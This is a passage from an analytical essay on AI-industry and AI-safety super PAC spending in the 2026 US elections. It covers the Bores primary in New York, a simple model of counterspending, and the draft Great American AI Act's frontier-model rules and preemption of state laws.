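So Leicht's claim is well supported for presidential elections and other prominent contests between the parties. It is weaker for a House primary that few people are following, where an early ad may be the first thing a voter hears about a candidate. The 2028 presidential primaries, which concern him most, fall in between. Voters won't be able to choose by party label, but they will hear a lot about the leading candidates even without super PAC ads.

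### What donors get from a congressional office

Kalla and Broockman had earlier run an experiment on politicians themselves, published in 2016 as *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. A liberal advocacy group, CREDO Action, asked 191 congressional offices for a meeting about a bill. It described the attendees as local campaign donors in some requests, chosen at random, and as local constituents in the others. When the attendees were described as donors, 12.5 percent of offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4 percent when they were described as constituents. Donors were three to four times as likely to get a meeting when other senior staff are counted as well.

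These percentages come from only a handful of offices, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the result fits Leicht's view that attention is cheap. The request left out how much the visitors had given, and the law limits what anyone can give to a candidate's campaign, so a few thousand dollars may be enough to get a hearing. The experiment did not test super PAC funders, who might get even better access.

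*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of how contributions affect votes in Congress. In roughly three out of four tests, contributions had no significant effect or seemed to have the opposite of the expected one. Getting politicians to care about AI safety, in Leicht's sense, takes more than a meeting but doesn't require changing their votes. The experiment therefore supports the first step of his argument but doesn't show whether politicians will still care when the industry starts advertising.

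It also gives no particular reason to found many new organizations. The offices responded to the visitors because they were donors, and any group that can bring donors to a meeting has that advantage. Leicht would have to show that a Republican office responds better to a donor who comes with a conservative group than to one who comes with Public First.

### Where the AI money went

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). At least $61 million came from the two main networks. The table combines data from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which covers the whole campaign, and its *Public First*, which stops on October 22.

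| | Leading the Future | Public First, to October 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on races | $37.6 million | $23.3 million |
| Number of races | 50 | 14 |
| For Democrats | $10.6 million | $15.6 million |
| For Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
| Against Democrats | $8.2 million | $0 |
| Against Republicans | $0 | $0.8 million |
| Largest item | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |
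| Next largest | $5.2 million for Darline Graham | $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee |

Public First's final total was at least half a million dollars higher, because most of its spending against one Colorado Republican came after October 22.

Leading the Future raised $80.8 million and spent less than half of it on races. Stan reports that it finished with just over $20 million left. The remaining $23 million or so probably went mostly to running costs and the network's nonprofit. Public First's spending was much more concentrated, with more than half going to a single House primary in New York, which Bores lost.

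Some of this money came from lab employees. Amodei and five other people who listed Anthropic as their employer gave Public First's super PACs about $3.2 million between early May and late June, according to Citation Needed. That is more than three times what the company's staff had given directly to candidates by the end of March, and they gave it well before the stock listing.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. They were much more cautious afterwards. When Sledge analyzed the filings in late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

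Sledge attributes the retreat to AI's growing unpopularity. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". But there are also ordinary reasons to spend this way. Research suggests that ads do more in primaries than in general elections, and a gift to a candidate who is sure to win goes to a future member of Congress.

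### Results in the close races

The most widely quoted verdict on the election is Molly White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). White looked at the twelve competitive races that had a declared winner by the morning after the vote and found that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine. Across all twelve, the two industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

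Those figures mostly reflect crypto spending. The crypto industry spent more than $64 million on the losing side of a single race, the Ohio Senate election. AI groups spent money in nine of the twelve races, but usually much less.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
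| Alabama 2nd | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado 8th | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back, $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
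| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Hinson lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R), including an ad from Alliance for a Better Future | Marshall lost |

The group You Can Push Back works mainly for AI regulation, although its money comes from Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group whose Kansas ad praised AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit.

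Leading the Future's candidates lost both of their races in the table, while Public First got the result it wanted in two of three. Party explains these results better than a voter preference for the safety side does. The Republican lost in eight of the nine races, regardless of who paid for the ads. Public First was on the winning side in Colorado because it opposed a Republican, and on the losing side in Alabama because it supported one.

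By the morning after the election, Democrats had flipped at least seven Senate seats, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993 (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*). Half of Leading the Future's spending had supported Republicans, a choice that would have looked shrewd in a good Republican year.

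The network's largest general-election loss was in South Carolina. Graham had first needed its help in a Republican runoff, which she won. She then lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Early accounts give lower totals for Graham than the $5.2 million in the table, with White counting nearly $4.1 million and Stan $4.8 million. Some of the money came from Building the Future, a committee the network set up late in the campaign to support candidates who favor data centers.

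Graham's runoff also shows that the record of AI money depends on which election one counts. Buckhout and Marques likewise won their primaries with AI money and lost in November. As far as White's account shows, Leading the Future spent nothing on Buckhout after March, so her November defeat is weak evidence about whether its ads worked.

### Why win rates and losses both mislead

A super PAC can get almost any win rate it wants by choosing easy races. The best example is Fairshake, the crypto network that Leading the Future copied. After the election, a spokesman told a newsletter that Fairshake had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, grouped the races by how close they had been. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive races, one more than expected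 from coin tosses. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost.

White's *Election results* matches crypto and AI spending in primaries to the winners in 88 seats. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them (91 percent), but only 72 percent of the dollars went to the winning side. They had spent small amounts on many near-certain winners and large amounts on a few candidates who might lose.

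White's tracker labels a general election competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or say it only leans toward one party. This works well for November but can hide a competitive primary. Super PACs of both industries spent about $2.8 million to support Ritchie Torres, a House Democrat from the Bronx, all but $5,000 of it in his primary. His seat was safe from Republicans, but he may have been vulnerable to another Democrat, in which case the money could have mattered.

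Spending on safe seats may also buy goodwill, which a win rate doesn't measure. A representative who would have won anyway may still remember that Leading the Future helped. Such spending belongs to Leicht's first threshold, getting politicians to care, although here the industry wants them to care about light regulation. One would have to judge it by how those members vote and which bills they sponsor in the next Congress.

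A defeat is also a poor measure of what the money did. Suppose Graham would have lost by eight points without the ads and lost by five with them. The ads would have had a large effect, but she would still have lost. Super PACs also tend to spend most on the races they are most afraid of losing, and Ohio is an obvious example. Heavy spending and defeat can therefore go together even when the ads work.

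The opposite mistake is to credit the money with every narrow win. In March, Public First's $1.6 million "likely helped" Valerie Foushee, a House Democrat from North Carolina, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). At the time, she led by just over 1,000 votes, with a recount pending. If the ads had persuaded just over 500 people to switch to her from her closest rival, they would account for her whole lead. That is plausible in a primary, but a union or a local newspaper could just as plausibly claim to have made the difference.

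A fairer test would compare candidates backed by AI money with candidates of the same party who were not, in districts with similar voting histories. If the backed Republicans lost as much ground as other Republicans, the ads probably did little. With nine close races and sums as small as $81,000 for a whole state, even this comparison would detect only a very large effect.

Fairshake spent much more, so its results allow a rough check against the research. In competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million of the crypto industry's $48.5 million, or 64 percent, went to winners. In competitive general elections, $13.5 million of Fairshake's roughly $72 million, or 19 percent, did. The difference fits the finding that ads persuade more people in primaries. But Fairshake may also have been better at picking winners in primaries, and nearly all its losses in November came from supporting Republicans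 in a Democratic year.

Heavy spending did not guarantee wins even in primaries. The two industries "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries in March, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). Crypto groups alone spent $10.3 million trying to stop Juliana Stratton, who won the Democratic nomination for the Senate and then the seat.

### What the two sides made of the results

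Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reports. Its opponents did badly in the close races. But the same article cites Fortune's finding that most Republicans with support from either network had lost, and Public First had spent more than a quarter of its money supporting Republicans. Its own largest bet had failed in June. The ballot measures on data centers are better evidence for Public First's view of public opinion. Voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 measures, and party labels didn't decide those votes. Still, people may oppose a nearby data center because they worry about electricity bills or noise, so the results are weak evidence of support for rules on frontier models.

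On the industry's side, Sam Altman had already concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Altman runs OpenAI but not Leading the Future, the network whose best-known backer is OpenAI's president. There is a more favorable case for the network's spending. It entered 50 races, mostly supported people who were likely to win, and helped defeat the one candidate it had seriously attacked. It can expect many members of the new Congress to listen to it. If its aim was to make friends, its spending in safe seats may have worked better than its results in close races suggest.

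Both accounts treat the election as a contest between the two networks, although most voters had probably never heard of either. In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, Piper (2026) called Leading the Future a failure before most results were in, arguing that the crypto industry's methods do not suit AI.

### Whether a reputation for ending careers is for sale

Those methods work more by making politicians afraid than by winning any particular seat. Fairshake raised most of its money from the crypto exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple, and Andreessen Horowitz. According to Citation Needed's *Networks*, its ads typically don't mention crypto and focus on whatever else might help or hurt the candidate. After the 2024 elections, it had a record to show other politicians. GZERO Media credits it with helping to elect more than 50 candidates, and Sherrod Brown, a Democratic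 senator from Ohio who was skeptical of crypto, had lost his seat. "Thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate," the Fairshake network announced. Brian Armstrong, who runs Coinbase, said that being anti-crypto was "a good way to end your career".

Brown then ran for Ohio's other Senate seat. The crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him out, nearly five times what it spent on any other race in 2026, but he won decisively. Strategists had seen the race as a major test of the industry's power (Lang and Price, *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, 2026). The Digital Chamber, a crypto trade group, called his return a major setback (EconoTimes, *Brown’s Ohio Win Is a Setback for Crypto, Digital Chamber Says*, 2026).

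Brown's two races make it doubtful that Fairshake caused his defeat in 2024. He was running in a state that Trump was winning easily, and he might well have lost even if there had been no crypto ads. In 2026 the national mood favored him, and the $64 million spent against him did not stop him. Politicians believed Fairshake when it took credit for the 2024 result, though it may have done little to cause it.

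That suggests money can buy a reputation, at least for a while. Politicians, like political scientists, cannot observe what would have happened without the ads. If the target loses after heavy spending, the safest course for colleagues is to avoid the subject. But the spending is risky, because colleagues also notice when a target survives. White argues that much of Fairshake's leverage came from lawmakers' fear, and that they now have much less reason to be afraid.

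Signs of this appeared before anyone voted. In September, Democrats stopped the Clarity Act, a major crypto bill, in the Senate, even though the industry's campaign money already threatened any senator with a difficult race. They may have disliked the bill for reasons money could not change. Fear of that money has not disappeared either. According to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026), the PACs had spent a little over $170 million of roughly $260 million, so they may have about $90 million left to start the next campaign.

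A threat of this kind works best on a subject that voters ignore. Few people choose a senator because of crypto policy, so a senator who gives in to the industry avoids a possible $10 million attack and loses almost no votes. Navigator Research's October poll suggests that voters no longer ignore AI. A politician who gave in to Leading the Future might avoid the ads but annoy voters who want regulation. A safety group that threatens an opponent of regulation has an advantage, because the target would already be on the unpopular side.

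Neither AI network has really tried to build the kind of reputation that Fairshake had. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores and almost nothing against anyone else. White told Michigan Public before the New York primary that one junior member would hardly affect AI law, and that the real aim was to send a message to other candidates. The message was confusing, because Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The network then moved to safe seats instead of choosing another opponent to punish.

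Public First was even less threatening. By October 22 it had spent only about $838,000 against candidates, 4 percent of its total, and nearly all of that went to a Republican primary in Florida. Carson has promised to protect allies, saying that no official who supports safeguards will "stand alone." The New York race showed that the network would spend heavily to keep that promise, but not that the protection works. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor a safety bill in 2027 can count on Public First's money, but the candidate who has received the most help from it so far lost.

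## Whether concentrated spending provokes opposition

That candidate, Alex Bores, is also Leicht's main example of counterspending. If Leicht is right about how counterspending works, a safety movement with one big network will keep spending large sums without gaining an advantage. The New York race supports part of this argument, but the order in which the two sides spent does not fit it well.

### The Democratic primary in New York's 12th district

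Bores, a state assemblyman, wanted to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was leaving a safely Democratic House seat in Manhattan. Nadler backed another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who had once worked for former mayor Michael Bloomberg. The third well-known candidate was Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family.

Leading the Future went after Bores because he had written the RAISE Act, and his campaign said the network had pledged $10 million to defeat him. The network mostly ignored Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law (WYSU, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, saw such spending much as White did, as partly a signal to other politicians. For that purpose, a law's author makes a better example than a co-sponsor.

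Think Big, the network's super PAC for Democrats, had spent $1.2 million against Bores by mid-February, according to its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, entered the race only after that, with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (February 19, 2026).

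A smaller group, Dream NYC, had started in December with the $50,000 from Daniel Ziegler of Anthropic. He gave it another $240,000 by February 11, according to the Campaign Finance Dashboard, an unofficial tracker. In May he added $500,000, according to Dream NYC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), a few weeks after an OpenAI employee gave $200,000. Ziegler had therefore supplied about two thirds of the $1.2 million the super PAC had raised by June 3, half a year before Anthropic's shares were listed.

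The table shows how the spending grew. The June figures come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* and from the two main super PACs' filings.

| Date in 2026 | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| February 13 | $1.2 million | Under $0.2 million |
| Early June | $4.2 million | $5.5 million |
| June 9 | $6.5 million | $3.9 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC alone |
| June 23, primary day | $8.2 million | $16 million to $19 million |

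Jobs and Democracy PAC spent at least $9 million in the last two weeks. Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor who funds You Can Push Back, joined in and had pledged another $3.5 million by mid-June, Fortune (2026) reported.

Few of the ads dealt with the dangers of AI. An early one against Bores warned of a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, but later ones attacked his old job at the software company Palantir and, his campaign complained, portrayed him as a friend of the AI industry. Leading the Future's donors included Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, as NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* points out. Elsewhere, the AI super PACs chose messages to please local voters. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, Think Big praised the Democrat Ben McAdams because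 he "fought back against MAGA", while an ad in Texas called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior".

The money became an issue even when the ads avoided AI. At a debate on June 4, Lasher suggested almost at once that Bores would be beholden to the tech companies supporting him, according to Fortune (2026). Bores was being attacked by one part of the industry while also facing criticism for accepting help from another.

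Lasher won with 39.1 percent of the vote to Bores's 35 percent, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* reported that the advertising tracker AdImpact ranked the race the second most expensive House primary on record. Leicht calls it a "low-salience" primary, which is hard to reconcile with that ranking.

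After losing, Bores said that Leading the Future had set out to frighten people and had "learned just how ready people are to push back". Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Asked about the loss, Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future said only that his group would keep supporting candidates who favor a national framework. Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

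Calvin may be right that the attacks made Bores famous. But Bores also had millions of dollars in friendly ads and a lot of press coverage, and nobody can say how many points each was worth. Leading the Future ended up with a congressman who co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wants a moratorium on building data centers.

### Where the $19 million comes from

Leicht writes that the safety side spent $19 million on Bores. That is roughly the total reported by all the AI groups supporting Bores, and Public First spent only part of it. The filings allow a low and a high estimate.

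| Group supporting Bores | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $13.2 million | $15.0 million |
| You Can Push Back | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Dream NYC | $0.9 million | $1.8 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
| Total | $16.4 million | $19.1 million |

The high estimate may count some ads twice. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* (2026) lists six digital ad buys of exactly $294,142 each by Jobs and Democracy PAC within three days. These could be six installments or one purchase reported in several filings. The Campaign Finance Dashboard shows $1.84 million in ads by Dream NYC by mid-June, almost exactly double the $919,000 that the group reported through June 3, when it had $104,000 left. Late donations could explain the gap, but so could double counting. Leicht's figure is therefore at the top of the plausible range.

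A bigger problem for Leicht's claim that an attacker can succeed with much less money is that the usual figures for the two sides leave out about $10 million that a Bloomberg-backed super PAC spent to promote Lasher. Including that money, Bores's opponents spent about $18 million, roughly as much as his supporters. Another group spent $2 million against Lasher, according to the Campaign Finance Dashboard's *Micah Charles Lasher*, though it is unclear which rival this helped.

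So the safety groups did not lose to a much smaller sum, and most of the money against them was not a response to their own spending. Bloomberg had an obvious reason to help a former aide, regardless of what anyone spent on AI.

### A simple model of counterspending

A simple mathematical model, which nobody has fitted to real elections, illustrates what Leicht's argument requires. Suppose two groups want opposite results in a race, and winning is worth V dollars to each. Each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, so if one spends x and the other y, the first wins with probability x/(x + y).

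Each group should keep spending until another dollar adds only one dollar to its expected winnings. For the first group, that point comes when V × y/(x + y)² equals 1. The same condition holds for the other group with x and y exchanged, so both spend V/4. If V is $20 million, each spends $5 million and has an even chance of winning. If V is $200 million, each spends $50 million. The additional $90 million in combined spending goes to consultants and television stations without changing either group's chance of winning.

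Similarly, Leicht reports that many early donors feel their money went into an escalating fight that "makes campaign operatives rich and ads expensive".

But the result changes when one side values a seat more than the other does. Suppose the safety side comes to value it at $40 million while the industry still values it at $20 million.

| What the seat is worth to each side | Safety side spends | Industry side spends | Safety side's chance |
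|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million to both | $5.0 million | $5.0 million | 1 in 2 |
| $40 million to safety, $20 million to industry | $8.9 million | $4.4 million | 2 in 3 |
| $40 million to both | $10.0 million | $10.0 million | 1 in 2 |

When only the safety side's stake doubles, the industry spends slightly less than before. The industry is now well behind, so each dollar improves its chances less, and some dollars are no longer worth spending. In this model, heavy spending on its own discourages opponents.

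Leicht therefore also has to assume that visible spending by one side makes the race matter more to the other. The rivalry he describes between the two networks could have this effect, because a race would then affect their reputations as well as decide a seat. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that Public First wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation. Leading the Future had a reason to deny it that claim, and probably a stronger one after Public First had spent millions.

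How much more is uncertain. By Bores's account, Leading the Future was supposed to spend $10 million. It spent about $8.2 million, even though his supporters spent far more than anyone in February had expected. If their money had greatly raised the industry's stake, the network would probably have exceeded its pledge, since it still had tens of millions of dollars in the bank. The pattern looks more like the middle row of the table than the bottom one.

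The industry's visible spending is a clearer case of provoking opposition. Leading the Future attacked first, on a large scale, which brought in Public First and helped make Bores a cause for donors across the country. Leading the Future disputes this. According to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, its spokesperson said that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war. Kovacevich argues that Leading the Future was itself a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws.

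The model leaves out much, including other candidates and limited budgets, and it ties votes too closely to spending. It also does not support staying out, because in the model a side that spends nothing always loses if its opponent spends anything. Operatives defended the spending on Bores with roughly this argument.

### Races in which only one network spent

Kovacevich said in late June that the two networks had so far fought each other in only one race, in New York. AI money had gone into 35 elections by then. If one network's spending regularly drew in the other, they should have met in many of those. Public First put $1.6 million into Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina without starting a similar fight. On the day Bores lost, two other New York Democrats were running with Think Big's support. Citation Needed found that it spent about $290,000 on Yvette Clarke and $1.1 million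 on Ritchie Torres. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) does not list either of their opponents among the candidates Jobs and Democracy PAC supported.

This is fairly strong evidence that spending does not automatically provoke opposing spending, but a shortage of money may explain part of the lack of response. Jobs and Democracy PAC had only $670,000 left at the end of September, so it could not have spent much in response in the fall. The networks also chose many races that were already safe, where the other side had nothing to gain by spending.

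New York differed from these races because Bores had written a well-known law, Leading the Future had announced it would stop him, and the seat was open. Counterspending seems most likely when one side publicly calls a particular race a test. Leicht's advice to avoid such tests is sensible, but a group can follow it without spending less. Public First could have spent the same money on ten low-profile primaries.

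### Candidates and voters who reject the money

Opponents can also respond to political money by attacking it, which is easy to do. Leicht says AI money had led congressional leaders to encourage members to take no position on AI. Bores made a similar claim about Democratic leaders in an op-ed before the primary, according to Gizmodo. He had an interest in presenting his race as a test of courage, and neither he nor Leicht names a candidate who kept quiet for this reason. Such silence would be hard to document because politicians who avoid the subject do not usually say so.

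Most public examples are of politicians who attacked the money and kept talking about AI. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, criticized AI super PACs during his campaign for the state Senate, and won in June. Lasher rejected both companies in his victory speech. Common Dreams reported that activists at Demand Progress Action built a website, AI Money Watch, to show voters which candidates Leading the Future was supporting. By the end of October, general-election candidates were competing to look like the stronger supporter of AI regulation, Sledge said in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026).

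This suggests that in the spring some politicians felt the fear Leicht describes, but that it weakened as voters turned against the industry. A politician who expects to gain votes by criticizing AI companies has less reason to avoid the subject.

Leading the Future still had $34 million on hand in the fall, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), so a lack of money does not explain its retreat to safe seats after the primaries. Public First did not force the retreat either, because it had little money left to threaten anyone with. If voters forced it, as Sledge believes, that supports Leicht's broader warning about backlash much more than his account of two networks matching each other's ads.

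Bot Mutiny also cites Sledge's finding that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules. Whatever its purpose, the arrangement makes it harder for outsiders to see what the network bought. A group that expects visible spending to provoke opposition may hide its spending instead of changing it, and safety groups could be tempted to do the same.

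### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

Donors close to effective altruism had already seen something similar in 2022, when Carrick Flynn ran in the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. Flynn was a researcher who had worked on AI policy and pandemic prevention, and he was almost unknown there. A super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, then a celebrated crypto billionaire, spent more than $10 million to support him, an extraordinary sum for a House primary.

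The money soon became the main story of the race. House Majority PAC, a super PAC that works to elect House Democrats and rarely takes sides in their primaries, also bought ads for Flynn, and several of his rivals jointly condemned its involvement. People wondered what a crypto billionaire in the Bahamas wanted from an Oregon congressman. The campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus supported Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, who won with about twice Flynn's share of the vote.

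Flynn's defeat fits Leicht's claim about small sums defeating large ones better than the New York race does, because Salinas's supporters spent much less than Bankman-Fried did. But there was no rival network to increase its spending in the race, and nobody was raising money against pandemic prevention. Local politicians objected to an outsider with one enormous donor, and voters had several familiar alternatives.

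The money may still have helped Flynn, who finished second in a crowded field and would have had little hope of doing so without any ads. But the race suggests that $10 million from a single source can become the best-known fact about a candidate with no local record. Ten donors with different politics, or $2 million from Bankman-Fried, might have looked less alarming.

### Would many small groups escape?

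Leicht expects opponents to find a varied field of organizations harder to attack than a few similar ones. New York offers a partial test, because at least four AI groups supported Bores, each with its own donors. Leading the Future's spokesperson treated them as one, telling The New Republic that Anthropic's "network of outside groups" had spent $21 million "across 5 dark-money super PACs".

The description was unfair to Dream NYC, which named its donors in its filings, but an opponent could easily find connections. Jorge Badillo, the treasurer who signed Dream NYC's report, also signed Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). Professional treasurers often work for many committees, so this does not show that the same people ran both, but an opponent could still use it to suggest a hidden network. As early as February, City & State (2026) had called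 Dream NYC "AI-industry funded" and pointed out its Washington address.

When there are several groups, suspicion of one can spread to the others. Politico found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting in favor of Bores, and evidence pointed to You Can Push Back. Its reporters also asked Dream NYC and Jobs and Democracy PAC whether they were responsible, according to The Verge Today (2026). If one of twenty safety groups behaved badly, reporters might question the other nineteen too.

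Leicht could fairly answer that this is not what he means by diversification. The four groups had different names and donors but backed the same candidate with much the same message. He wants groups that disagree, including some that appeal to Republicans and some that would never have chosen Bores. Nobody has tried that on a large scale, so the New York race shows only that separate committees are not enough.

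Even real differences between funders might not protect the candidates they support. Leading the Future targeted Bores because of his law, before the safety groups had spent much on him, and presumably would have done so whoever was funding him. Innovation Council Action, a group supported by David Sacks, planned to grade lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the grades to decide whom to oppose, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A Republican who voted for strict safety rules would get a bad grade whether the money came from Public First or from a conservative group hostile to Public First.

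New groups may also attack candidates more often than old ones, because they need to show donors what they can do. Public First rarely attacked candidates in 2026, but the newer Guardrails Alliance did. Gold (2026) reported in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* that Tomorrow Together, another newcomer, bought $2.5 million in ads against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas. If twenty groups each looked for a race in which to prove themselves, they could cause more counterspending than one large network that chose its races carefully.

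Leicht's plan avoids provoking opposition only if most of the new groups follow his recommendation to help politicians find a position on AI before anyone buys ads. Such advice gives opponents little to respond to, but that would be just as true if Public First gave it.

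## Whether to trade state laws for a federal safety law

Lori Trahan, a House Democrat from Massachusetts, had spent months negotiating the Great American AI Act with Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, when a safety group began advertising against her position on AI. Their bill would suspend many state AI laws for three years in exchange for federal safety rules. By Leicht's account, the established safety groups opposed it because they thought they could get better terms later. The offers made since then provide a first test of that judgment.

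The sponsors published the 269-page text on June 4, 2026, as a discussion draft, meaning that they wanted comments before formally introducing a bill.

### What the draft would require of the labs

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply to any company that has trained one and has more than $50 million in yearly revenue. The heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million.

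A company in the larger group would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework would have to explain how the company determines that a model could be dangerous, how it protects the model from theft, and how it decides whether to release the model or use it internally. Companies of both sizes would have to publish a report with each new model, including the results of their risk assessments. They would also have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. If an incident put lives in immediate danger, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

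The main concern is "catastrophic risk", a material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk has to come from the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

The draft's most ambitious part would require each large company to be audited every six months by an organization licensed by CAISI. The auditors could see unredacted records and would judge both whether the company had obeyed the law and whether its precautions were adequate. But under the draft, precautions count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor who expected a model to cure several diseases could therefore approve it despite a considerable chance of disaster.

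A violation could cost up to $1 million, and each day would count as a new violation, so a year-long breach could cost up to $365 million. State attorneys general could sue as well as the federal government because, Trahan said, "everyone is a little fearful of under enforcement in a Trump administration." However, a state could not sue over a violation while a federal suit about it was pending, so a slow federal case could delay the state's.

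The penalties also have a gap. A company could be fined for refusing to hire an auditor or withholding records, but if the auditor recommended a fix, the company would only have to describe the actions it had taken, "if any".

The draft authorizes $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal 2029, lets it charge fees, and allows it to pay technical experts more than the usual government salaries. But CAISI's authority would end after three years, along with the transparency rules, the audits and the preemption of state laws, unless Congress renewed them.

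The schedule for the first audits is tight. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to establish the center and another three months to appoint a director, who would then have to write rules and license auditors before the first audits were due at the end of the first year. Companies would have a year to publish their frameworks. The clause that suspends state laws has no such delay, so there might be up to a year when neither the states nor the federal government requires a framework.

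### Which state laws it would displace

The draft would override any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development covers everything a company does before releasing a model, including choosing what to train it for and deciding whether it is safe enough. States would keep their general laws, such as those on fraud, and their rules for how people and companies use AI after release.

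The federal duties cover only the most capable models from companies with substantial revenue, but the preemption of state laws covers anyone developing any AI model.

Three state laws resemble the federal draft most closely. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them with it in detail.

| | Federal draft | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
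| Published frameworks and model reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Every six months, by licensed auditors | No | No | Yes, but no licensing system |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, counted daily | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

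The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the federal penalties may be weaker because they are limited to $1 million a day, a limit the state laws do not clearly set. For a violation that lasts months, though, the federal fine could be much larger because it is counted by the day. The federal definition of a safety incident is broader in that it does not require anyone to be hurt. But unlike the state laws, it does not specifically mention a model that deceives its developer to avoid monitoring.

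Trahan's office described these three laws as "federalized", because similar national rules would replace them. It also said the draft would preempt a California law on training data and part of another on watermarks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Charlie Bullock thinks the list is much longer. He works at LawAI, whose analysis helped defeat the 2025 moratorium. The table combines the office's list with Bullock's assessments in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026).

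| State law | What it covers | Likely effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Safety of frontier models | Suspended, with similar federal rules |
| California AB 2013 | Summaries of training data | Suspended |
| Part of California SB 942 | Watermarks on AI content | Suspended |
| Texas TRAIGA | Among other things, building AI to produce child sexual abuse material | Almost certainly suspended where it regulates development |
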